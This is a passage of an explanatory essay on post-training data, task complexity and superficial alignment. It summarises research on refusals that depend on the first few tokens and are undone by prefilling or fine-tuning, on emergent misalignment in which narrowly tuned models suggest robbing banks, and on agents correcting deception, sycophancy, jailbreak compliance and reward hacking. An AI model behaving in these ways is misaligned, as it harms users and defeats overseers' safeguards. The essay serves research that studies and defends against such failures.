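| Olmo3 32B | GSM8K | 1.2 million bits (151 kilobytes) | 78.4% |
| Olmo3 7B | GSM8K | 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) | 67.6% (its best) |
| SmolLM3 3B | GSM8K | 50 billion bits (6.2 gigabytes) | 58.4% (its best) |
| Olmo3 7B | English to French | 3,992 bits (499 bytes) | 34.4 BLEU, up from 22.6 |

A 545-byte (4,360-bit) program has no room for an ordinary adapter, so it must use a prompt or a handful of training examples. The script takes up most of this space, at 3,704 bits if it uses a prompt and 2,832 if it trains on examples, which leaves roughly 650 to 1,500 bits for the prompt or examples. Running the unadapted model already takes a 2,952-bit script, so the improvement required only about 1,400 more bits.

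For a program this short, leaving library code out of the length matters a good deal. In theory, switching to another programming system changes every length by at most a constant, but that constant could easily exceed 4,358 bits. A library with a good mathematics prompt built in would also make the program shorter, which the researchers say they avoided. The figure shows that the added information is very small, but its exact value means little.

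For Olmo3 32B, reaching 78.4% took about 275 times as many bits as reaching 72.2%, and even the largest programs did not score much higher. Raghavendra and colleagues' rising scores fit this pattern, in which most of the score takes few bits and the rest takes many.

SmolLM3 looks like a counterexample, because its score levels off only once the program reaches 6.2 gigabytes. That is about the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program is apparently a complete copy of the fine-tuned model. The true complexity is probably much lower. The GSM8K training set is about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A program containing this data could produce the same weights by repeating the fine-tuning, provided it could reproduce the training run exactly. It would be over a thousand times shorter, though slower to run.

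### What post-training does to the curve

After post-training, SmolLM3's best score rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) hardly improved the post-trained models' scores, while the pretrained Olmo3 7B had needed 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

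However, the post-training data for both SmolLM3 and Olmo3 included training data for these two tests. SmolLM3's contained questions based on the GSM8K training set and instructions that followed IFEval's rules. Post-training may therefore have stored in the weights information that the program would otherwise have had to contain. The researchers acknowledge that this could explain part of the effect, and ran two further tasks to separate out that part.

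The measure also excludes the model's weights, however they were trained. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion different tokens, about 150 gigabytes of data, and none of it counts toward the length of a program that starts from the post-trained model. A short program for such a model therefore shows that the model is easy to use, but doesn't show how much training it took to make it so.

### Changing only the output layer

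A different measure looks at where in the model the change occurs. A language model's layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h, and an output layer W converts h into a score for each possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, kept all the base model's earlier layers fixed and trained only a correction to the last one:

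scores = (W + ΔW) h

They trained the correction ΔW to match the token probabilities of the developer's tuned model. The correction can change which words the model chooses but not how it combines information from different parts of the text. They define whatever it recovers as superficial and the rest as deeper knowledge.

| Model | GSM8K: base | GSM8K: new output layer | GSM8K: tuned | TruthfulQA: base | TruthfulQA: new output layer | TruthfulQA: tuned |
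|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4% | 27.7% | 44.0% | 33% | 64% | 75% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8% | 67.0% | 72.3% | 40% | 65% | 74% |

On the two Llama models, the new output layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics, 78% of the gain in truthfulness, and all of the measured reduction in toxic and harmful answers. It recovered less of the mathematics gain on the other models, about 25% for Mistral and 38% for Qwen. The truthfulness figure is less certain because the TruthfulQA test had only 100 questions.

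In one example, the models had to find the total price of three kinds of pastry. The base model added the three prices per dozen and ignored the quantities. With the new output layer, it worked step by step and correctly found costs of $204, $160 and $330, but gave their sum as $894 instead of $694. The tuned model added them correctly. Chen and colleagues take such errors as evidence that alignment also involves reasoning that an output layer can't supply.

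Vergara-Browne and colleagues object that there is no reason to limit "superficial" to what a change in the output layer can achieve. When they applied the method to Olmo3 7B, it gave neither short programs nor high accuracy. Output layers are also large. Llama 2 7B's has about 131 million weights, so a correction to all of them takes about 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. The objection seems right to me for reasoning. A base model may well be able to add three numbers but need a small change in its earlier layers to do so reliably, and this measure would count that change as deep even if it took very few bits.

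The layers that tuning changes most are not necessarily the ones where a change helps most, which supports the objection. Zhao and colleagues, whose layer-wise study found the largest changes in the final layers, also divided OLMo2 models into five blocks of layers and tuned selected blocks on GSM8K. In the 1-billion-parameter model, tuning only the block nearest the output gave 13.5% accuracy, compared with 19% for tuning all the layers. In the 7-billion-parameter model, tuning a single middle block gave 37.5%, compared with 28% for all layers. The middle layers' advantage was only about 3 points in the two larger models, but the block nearest the output also did worst on a toxicity test.

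Swapping blocks of layers between the base and tuned models had tiny effects. The 13-billion-parameter model's reported MMLU scores moved by only 0.001 to 0.003, so the swaps provide little evidence about where the new behavior is located. The study covers only supervised tuning, and reinforcement learning may change a model in other places.

### Bits that a model elicits and bits that it learns

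Program length doesn't show directly whether a model already had an ability. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, offer a measure meant to help with this question. During the first pass through n training examples, they add up the model's loss on each one just before it trains on it. They then subtract the loss that the final model would have on n new examples:

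excess description length = (sum of losses at first sight) − n × (final model's average loss on new examples)

Suppose four examples take 5, 2, 1 and 1 bits to encode when the model first sees them, and new examples take 1 bit each with the final model. The result is 9 − 4 = 5 bits, which is the amount of information from the training data that also helps with new cases. If the labels are random, the result is about zero, however much the model memorizes.

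Donoway and colleagues use simplified examples to suggest how eliciting and teaching would differ. If a model already has several possible ways to respond, one example may be enough to select the right one. If a task has many separate parts, each new example can add useful information until the model has seen every part. Learning the answer format also produces an early burst of information, so they advise counting only the tokens of the answer itself.

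*Bits That Count* (2026) applies the measure to language models and reports that a few bits in a single example can often produce much of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. The number of bits depends on the training method, including the learning rate. A low number can also mean that the model learned nothing, so researchers have to interpret it alongside the gain in score.

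### A short program can be hard to find

Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the procedure that produced it. A short program can therefore be hard to find, just as a six-digit code contains only about 20 bits but can take a million attempts to guess. For IFEval, they had a post-trained reasoning model, Olmo3 32B Thinking, write ten answers to each of about 15,000 prompts, and kept the correct ones. The program's length includes any of these answers it uses as examples, but not the training of the model that wrote them.

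An extreme case comes from Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training just 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes, and its score on GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Their adapter changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the original weights, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which many layers share.

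Finding those 13 numbers took reinforcement learning on all 7,500 training problems. Each run made three passes through the data with four attempts at each problem, for a total of 90,000 attempts, and a program checked every attempt against a reference answer. The researchers tried seven learning rates, with three runs each. Supervised tuning of the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution makes the model learn many irrelevant details, whereas a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, all of it about whether the attempt succeeded.

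The 26 bytes leave out the code that applies the adapter, so they are not comparable with the 545 bytes of the earlier program. The model had also already been post-trained, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining. The size of the gain also depends on the set-up. In another experiment, which used harder training problems, training 13 numbers raised the same model's GSM8K score only from 88.2% to 91.8%. Across six mathematics tests, however, it raised the model's average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from training all the weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can close up to half of a performance gap.

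### What a score on one test covers

Task complexity describes average performance on one set of inputs. A program that gets 72.2% on GSM8K might do badly on longer problems or make the model worse at everything else, and its length would not reflect either failure. The score can be misleading even within a task. Olmo3 7B with random weights reached 26.6% on IFEval, presumably because even meaningless text can obey some of the benchmark's rules.

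The framework also requires a scoring rule, and many of the qualities people want from an assistant have no simple one. Code can check a sum, but people or a judge model must assess whether advice is honest or tactful, and the program's length doesn't include that judgment. Vergara-Browne and colleagues call models "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid confusion with AI safety research.

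## Does a small amount of training make a model safe?

A short prompt or a few hundred examples can bring out much of a model's ability at mathematics. Safety works the same way to some extent, since small sets of examples can teach a model to refuse or help it keep refusing. But the refusals may depend on little more than the opening words of an answer, and training on a few thousand examples of flawed code can make a well-behaved assistant recommend crime.

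### What thirteen examples can show

LIMA's thousand training examples included 13 with toxic or malicious prompts. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that declined all or part of each request and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 24 of the 30 sensitive test prompts mentioned earlier, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused some requests outright, such as one for a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malice was implied.

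These samples are too small to show much. The 95% confidence interval for the share of safe answers runs from about 63% to 90% for all 30 prompts, and from 31% to 83% for the ten malicious ones. The difference between the malicious prompts and the rest could also be chance. If six unsafe answers fell at random among 30 prompts, at least four would land on the ten malicious ones about 8% of the time.

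Even a perfect score wouldn't have shown that the model was safe, since a model that fails on one such prompt in ten would still pass all 30 about 4% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 safe answers in a row.

The safety test also didn't include a version of LIMA trained without the 13 examples, so it's unclear what they added. They may have been enough to teach the form of a refusal. In Lin and colleagues' tests, base models gave much safer answers with the URIAL prompt, which contains only one refusal. Recognizing an implied bad intention is harder, and 13 examples can't cover many of the ways people express one.

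### Safety in the first few words

Refusals tend to begin the same way. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat 330 harmful instructions, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these words matter, they supplied the opening words of an answer to base models, which had no safety training, and let the models continue from there.

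| Opening words supplied | Harmful answers, Llama 2 7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A text that opens with a refusal rarely goes on to comply, and the base models had evidently learned this pattern in pretraining. Safety training could therefore look successful while changing only the first few words of a response.

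To find out whether real safety training takes this shortcut, the researchers compared aligned and base models along answers that complied with the harmful instructions. At each position k, they measured the KL divergence, which shows how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D_k = Σ p_aligned(v) × log( p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) )

The sum covers every possible next token v, given the instruction and the answer so far. D is 0 if the two models assign the same probabilities to these tokens. If the aligned model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the base model does so 30% of the time, D is about 1.14, counting refusal and non-refusal as the only two options.

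For both the Llama and Gemma models, D was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Lin and colleagues counted shifted tokens in the aligned model's own answers. D is measured on answers the aligned model would rarely give, so it shows how little safety training had changed beyond the first few tokens.

Ordinary training gives a model little reason to change the later tokens. The probability of a whole harmful answer h to an instruction x is

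p(h | x) = p(h₁ | x) × p(rest of h | x, h₁)

The probability that a model gives a harmful answer is the probability that it starts one multiplied by the probability that it then continues. If training lowers the first probability to 0.001, the total can't exceed 0.001, whatever the second is. Training then does little to lower the second. People who write training examples don't write refusals that begin halfway through a harmful answer, and in reinforcement learning, a model that reliably refuses from the start produces almost no harmful answers to penalize. Such a model passes ordinary safety tests, but people can undo this kind of training.

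As a remedy, Qi and colleagues propose "safety recovery examples", in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal. They built 256 of them, each from a harmful instruction x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r, and minimized

loss = 0.2 × [ −log p(r | x, first k tokens of h) ] + 0.8 × [ −log p(y | x′) ]

Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. In the second term, which keeps the model helpful, x′ is a harmless instruction from Alpaca's data and y is the model's own earlier answer to it.

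After this training, Llama 2 7B Chat continued to differ from its base model much further into a harmful answer. It also resisted three kinds of attack better. The attack success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5% in one test and from 36.5% to 18.4% in another. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. The 256 examples made the model safer, but Meta had already trained it for safety.

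Refusals can also weaken by accident. When the researchers tuned the same chat model to summarize dialogues, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They kept the rate down to 3.2% by restricting changes to the first five tokens of an answer. Their method multiplies the usual training signal at position t by

w_t = 2σ( β_t × [ log p_aligned(y_t) − log p_new(y_t) ] )

The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model's probability for the token rises above the original model's. When it is twice the original's, w is 0.4 for the second to fifth tokens, where β is 2, but still 0.97 for later tokens, where β is 0.1. The summaries were nearly as good as with ordinary tuning, but on GSM8K the restriction lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

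How far into a response safety training has an effect seems to depend on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses at each position. Training in planned stages suppressed these tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO did, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens.

A model's activations may also carry signs of harm late in a response, when the model is no longer likely to refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) took the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, inserted it partway through a response, and examined the model's activations there. These activations distinguished harmful responses from harmless ones more clearly as the response went on. Activations at the tokens the model had written itself distinguished them much less clearly.

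### Safety as a choice between answering and refusing

In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, Li and Kim (2026) propose a version of the superficial alignment hypothesis for safety alone. They propose that safety training teaches a model capable of carrying out harmful requests to choose correctly between fulfilling a request and refusing it, and gives the model a few stock refusals. Under their hypothesis, the model needs no new knowledge to make this choice.

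The first test compared a model's activations for a harmful question alone, the question followed by words of refusal, and the question followed by words of compliance. The activations for the question alone were closer to the refusal version in safety-trained models and to the compliance version in models without safety training. The hypothesis predicts this result, but any model that is about to refuse would probably show the same pattern, however complicated its training.

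Li and Kim then removed different units of the model (its input channels and output neurons) to see which ones safety depended on. Only 1.3–1.4% of the units mattered for safety alone. Others mattered for both safety and general ability, and at least 20% mattered for neither. Li and Kim then froze the safety units and the most important shared ones, 7.5% of the model in all, and tuned the rest for a new task. The model kept much more of its safety than it did without the freezing.

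A small set of units may still need many examples to train. The hypothesis is also narrow because it treats safety as refusal. That yes-or-no decision can itself be hard to get right, as LIMA's failures with implied malice suggest. Li and Kim acknowledge that they offer no specific solution to adversarial prompts, and add that if models could keep choosing correctly throughout an answer, the word "superficial" might no longer be needed. In a separate paper, *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (2025), Li and Kim attribute the weakness to an assumption that models will learn to reason about safety implicitly during alignment.

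Features of a request that have nothing to do with harm can also affect whether a model gives a harmful answer. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025) found that 32 of 36 models gave harmful answers more often when a harmful request also included wording about style, such as asking for a list. Tuning a model on harmless instructions in one style made it less safe against harmful requests in the same style.

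Their defense is to mix in 50 safety examples rewritten to match the style of the tuning data. They tested it by tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 10,000 harmless instructions to write poems. Without safety examples, the rate of harmful answers to poem requests rose by 39 percentage points. It rose by 17 points with safety examples in their original, varied styles, and fell by 1.5 points with matched ones. In this test, 50 examples were enough to preserve the model's existing refusals only when they matched the style of the tuning data.

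### A narrow lesson with broad effects

Refusing harmful requests is only part of safety, because a model can also give a harmful answer to a harmless question. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with insecure code. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the data presented the insecure code as educational.

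*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote 6,000 questions with one set of correct answers, one set of obviously wrong answers and one set of subtly wrong answers. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

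Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more than obviously wrong ones. Training on correct answers caused none. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one model tuned only on bad advice about cars gave robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as its first three suggestions.

Training can misalign a model even when only some of the data is bad. In sets of 6,000 examples, Wang and colleagues saw mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice, or 1,500 answers, was subtly wrong. For code, 75% of the examples had to be bad. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when a grader rewarded wrong answers.

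Published rates of misalignment vary with the model, data and grader. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent. Researchers choose test prompts that might draw out bad behavior, such as asking what the model would do as ruler of the world, so the rates don't show how often an ordinary user would see a misaligned answer.

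### Why the lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They found the features that became more active after tuning on bad data, then strengthened or weakened them. One had an especially strong effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the tuned models. In pretraining text, it was most active on speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

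This suggests how training on a narrow task could change a model's behavior more broadly. In pretraining, a model learns to write like many kinds of characters. Writing like a malicious one makes wrong answers more likely, so it lowers the loss on a dataset of wrong answers. But malicious characters also do many other bad things, so the model becomes more likely to do those too. The result with educational code fits this account, since flawed code in a lesson doesn't imply a malicious author.

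A rival explanation, that narrow tuning weakens earlier safety training and older behavior returns, can't fully account for the misalignment. Wang and colleagues also tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared the harmlessness scores of misaligned Qwen models with those of the base model, question by question. On the two larger sets of questions, the average correlation was 0.30, so the base model's scores accounted for only about 9% of the variation in the misaligned models' scores.

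Training may also make a model generally bad more easily than bad in only one field. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning-rate schedules to see whether a model could learn risky financial advice equally well while becoming less broadly misaligned. None of the schedules made a meaningful difference, though they tested only one model and one dataset. This account is compatible with the persona explanation, because a general character may be easier to learn than a special rule for financial questions.

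### Small data works in both directions

Wang and colleagues found that reversing misalignment took far less data than causing it. They took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 updates with four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers counted as misaligned. Fine-tuning it instead on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the figure to 0.5%.

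The repair may have been less complete than these figures suggest. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors were still above their original level after 180 updates. The model repaired with health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. A few good examples can evidently suppress the broad misbehavior while leaving some of the tendency to write insecure code.

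It is hard to predict from reading training data whether it will make a model misaligned. Zhang and colleagues tuned models on chemistry questions from online forums, using either the highest-voted or the lowest-voted answers. The lowest-voted answers caused more misalignment, but even the highest-voted ones caused some. LIMA also used votes to choose its Stack Exchange answers, but it started from a base model, while Zhang and colleagues started from models with safety training that further tuning could weaken. Earlier, Wang and colleagues had found broad misalignment from human-written data only when the tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

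Examining a model's internal activations helps somewhat in judging its safety. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on the test questions before tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards, and the predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still showed no misalignment in tests. Monitoring such features could warn developers early, at least about a kind of misbehavior they already know about. Checking the model is even more important with subliminal learning, because even a careful reader would find nothing wrong with the data.

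### Text about AI in pretraining

If pretraining supplies the characters that later training brings out, developers might change those characters by changing the pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For one model, they removed most text about AI. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

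The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with a good and a bad course of action for an AI assistant. They wrote synthetic documents describing situations like those in the questions drawn from articles, but wrote none for the textbook questions. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option.

| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
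| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped a lot, including on the textbook questions, so the model hadn't merely memorized particular situations. The evidence that bad documents do harm is much weaker. They made no difference on the textbook questions. Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score of 45% or 51% may mean that the model had little preference either way.

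The benefit of pretraining on good documents also survived further training. All the models received the same instruction tuning and preference training, including more than 170,000 safety examples. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless answers, the model pretrained on good documents then chose the bad option on 9% of the article questions, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, and average scores on seven tests of ability fell by at most 4 percentage points. But the questions only test whether a model chooses the better of two written options, which is easier than behaving well unprompted.

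The added documents were a small share of the training data, but they came to about 5.5 billion tokens, more than 7,000 times as many as in LIMA's whole training set. Other language models wrote these documents. Those models had been through post-training, so Tice and colleagues also drew on the human judgments behind it.

The documents described what the AI did and explained why it avoided the other option. Reasons might help a model extend good conduct to new situations, and Anthropic's current constitution for Claude relies heavily on explanation. The result with educational code also suggests that context can change what a model learns from an example. But none of Tice and colleagues' four main models was trained on the same good conduct without the reasons, so we can't tell from their results whether training with reasons generalizes better than training on examples alone.

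## How much human supervision do current models use?

Developers who publish their training recipes usually use hundreds of thousands or millions of examples, and other models wrote most of the answers. People still supply many of the questions and many of the reference answers and tests used to check whether an answer is right. In a 2026 study from Anthropic's fellowship program, AI agents also devised the training methods, but people chose what the agents should fix and how to measure it.

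### Published recipes, stage by stage

Tice and colleagues took their instruction tuning and preference training from Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes Think models, which reason at length before they answer, and Instruct models, which answer directly. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) gives the recipe for a smaller model that can do both. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon took a public 106-billion-parameter base model through eight stages of post-training.

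Ai2's Tülu 3, from 2024, was already on a similar scale. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports 866,138 examples in the version of Tülu 3's instruction data that Ai2 adapted for OLMo 2. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner put Tülu 3's preference data at roughly 300,000 pairs.

| Recipe and stage | Source of prompts | Source of responses | Judge | Size |
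|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, preference training | People and models | A pool of models | Judge model | About 300,000 pairs |
| SmolLM3, general reasoning | Public datasets | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B | Not stated | 35 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3, instruction tuning | Public datasets | Existing answers, with Qwen3-32B filling gaps | Not stated | 1.8 billion tokens |
| SmolLM3, preference training | Tülu 3 and other datasets | Tülu 3's pool, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | Judge model, or none | Not stated |
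| Olmo 3 Think 7B, instruction tuning | Chatbot users, public problem sets and models | Mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 | Programs and filters | 2,268,468 examples |
| Olmo 3 Think, preference training | Mostly the same kinds of source | Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B | None | 200,000 pairs |
| Olmo 3 Think, reinforcement learning | Public datasets | The model in training | Programs for 80% of prompts, Qwen3-32B for the rest | 104,869 prompts |
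| Rufus-Air, instruction tuning | 17 public datasets | Existing answers, many from models such as DeepSeek-R1 | Format checks | 9,014,929 examples |
| Rufus-Air, mathematics, science and puzzles | Public problems and generated puzzles | The model in training | Programs | 121,161 prompts |
| Rufus-Air, programming | Contest problems and rewritten ones | The model in training | Programs | 29,405 problems |
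| Rufus-Air, following instructions | Mainly models | The model in training | Programs and a judge model | About 27,000 prompts |
| Rufus-Air, using tools | Public and generated tasks | The model in training | Programs, and a judge model for web search | About 8,000 tasks |

The last stage of Rufus-Air, which the table omits, trains the model on open-ended answers. Chang and colleagues call this stage reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the scores come from a public reward model. They collected no new human labels at any stage. Hugging Face likewise reports that SmolLM3 used only public datasets.

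The number of examples overstates their variety. Olmo 3's largest source has 752,997 mathematics examples, but each problem appears about 16 times with different solutions, so there are only about 47,000 problems. The number of examples is also a poor guide to how much text the model learns from. In Rufus-Air, mathematics and coding-agent examples make up 19% of the instruction examples but 49% of the tokens the model trains on.

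### What people still supply

Only about 4% of the Olmo 3 Think examples have prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, or from Open Assistant. Most of the rest are mathematics and programming problems, or instructions with constraints that a program can check. People wrote many of the original problems, and about 30% of Rufus-Air's programming set comes from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Chang and colleagues also wrote a pool of simple instructions by hand. A model then combined these into harder instructions with two to six constraints each.

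Ai2 had a judge model label some of the preference data for its Instruct models. For its Think models, it used no judge, and nobody compared the individual answers. It assumed that an answer from Qwen3-32B would be better than one from Qwen3-0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size. The larger model averaged 83.2 on Ai2's benchmarks and the smaller one 35.1, so the assumption must usually hold for reasoning problems. It is less reliable for questions of tone or values, where a larger model isn't necessarily closer to what people want.

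The contrast between the two answers mattered more than the better answer alone. When Ai2 further instruction-tuned a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model on only the Qwen3-32B answers, its average score fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer those answers over the weaker ones raised the average to 72.9. The model apparently had little left to learn from imitating Qwen, but it could still learn from the difference between good and bad answers.

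People also decide when a model is ready. Ai2 asked each candidate model a set of informal questions and read the answers before choosing a version. Chang and colleagues manually reviewed suspicious overlaps between training data and benchmarks.

None of these counts includes the human feedback that went into the teacher models. Chang and colleagues name more than a dozen models used to produce their public datasets. Ai2 used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write test cases for code, and a smaller version of it for some tool-use examples.

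The counts also leave out instruction data that developers now add before post-training. Ai2 put instructions and reasoning traces into the later part of Olmo 3's base training, which raised the average score of an intermediate base model from 48.8 to 50.7. *It's All Training* (2026) goes further, using a fully synthetic pretraining corpus that teaches a model to follow instructions and answer in a set format. Two small models with the same design, pretrained on ordinary text, gave no valid multiple-choice answers until they were post-trained. With such a corpus, developers could cut the number of post-training examples to zero without reducing the data that teaches the model to be an assistant.

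### Why not stop at a thousand?

One reason is breadth. Ai2 trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training after adding up to 100,000 examples of another kind. The table shows some of the scores.

| Training data | MATH | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval (chat) | IFEval (constraints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning examples only | 74.6 | 35.4 | 19.0 | 35.7 |
| Plus WildChat and Open Assistant | 74.0 | 28.7 | 38.5 | 48.8 |
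| Plus instructions with constraints | 74.5 | 25.0 | 34.2 | 70.4 |
| Plus safety examples | 74.2 | 31.7 | 33.0 | 40.9 |
| Plus verified problems from SYNTHETIC-2 | 82.0 | 39.6 | 26.9 | 53.4 |

A model trained on 100,000 reasoning examples could still be poor at following simple constraints. Each addition helped with some tasks, and three of the four made the model worse at code, so Ai2 included at least part of every dataset it tested. The experiment doesn't show that each kind of task needs 100,000 examples, because the table has no smaller additions. A broad set of a few thousand examples might have given much of the same benefit, but developers have little reason to find out because generated data is so cheap. At Magpie's lower price, a million short chat examples cost $120.

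Developers also want a model to solve problems on the first attempt. During Rufus-Air's programming stage, the share of test problems it solved on the first attempt rose from 68.6% to 75.9%, while the share it solved within eight attempts rose from 85.1% to 87.4%. Most of the gain came on problems the model could already solve sometimes, as expected if training mainly brings out existing ability.

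A large instruction set also doesn't necessarily make a model good at long conversations. After nine million examples and two stages of reinforcement learning, Rufus-Air scored only 31.1 on Multi-challenge, a test of following instructions across several turns. The next stage included about 13,000 conversations in which one model played a difficult user who changed earlier requests and tried to make the assistant fail. The score rose to 55.8. LIMA had improved greatly at conversation with 30 extra dialogues, but its users were not trying to make it fail.

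Tool use requires a different kind of training, because the model has to act, read the result and recover from mistakes. Olmo 3 Instruct's data includes 227,579 tool-use examples, about a tenth of the total. Rufus-Air also trained on about 2,000 tasks in simulated environments, where a program checked whether the model had, for instance, created the right playlist. This raised its score on a simulated retail service test from 74.0 to 83.8.

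The reinforcement learning sets can be this small partly because developers choose tasks of the right difficulty. With GRPO, a model learns nothing from a task when its attempts all succeed or all fail. For web search, Chang and colleagues began with 36,614 questions, removed those the model could answer without searching, and had it attempt each of the others eight times. They kept the roughly 2,200 it got right one to three times, so no one graded the questions by hand. But the model makes many attempts at each task, so it still trains on far more text than the number of tasks suggests.

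Safety results are weaker evidence that more training data alone helps. Olmo 3 Think 7B trained on 89,642 safety examples, nearly 7,000 times as many as LIMA, but scored only 65.8 out of 100 on Ai2's safety tests after instruction tuning. The 7B Instruct model scored 89.5. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the Think model's safety answers, which may partly explain its low score, since a Qwen model distilled from R1 scored only 54.0.

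More data can also be wasted or harmful. Rufus-Air's test scores levelled off before the model had finished its first pass through the nine million examples. Ai2 had to tune the size of Olmo 3's preference dataset because training for too long made the model worse. These results agree with the data-selection studies, in which a set that covers the right tasks often does better than a larger one that doesn't.

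### What closed laboratories disclose

Chang and colleagues complain that most accounts of post-training read "more like a system card than like a reproducible recipe", and that developers disclose least about the details another team would need. Companies publish system cards to describe a model's abilities and risks, not to show how many human labels they used. Anthropic's account of how it trains on Claude's constitution describes Claude writing and ranking responses, but does not specify how many judgments people still make.

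The study by Chen and colleagues, published on Anthropic's alignment blog in August 2026, gives a partial view of how the company trains its models. It describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received initial supervised training, including data relevant to alignment, but not most of what Anthropic calls its production alignment training. The researchers cite Tülu 3 and Llama 2 Chat, rather than Anthropic's own pipeline, as examples of pipelines that use more data.

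### AI agents that devise the training

In the main part of their study, Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents can find training methods that correct a model's faults. They chose ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), compliance with jailbreaks, and reward hacking. For each failure, they picked an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that showed it clearly.

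Four agents first surveyed the research literature. Five others, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings before trying again.

On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

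closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

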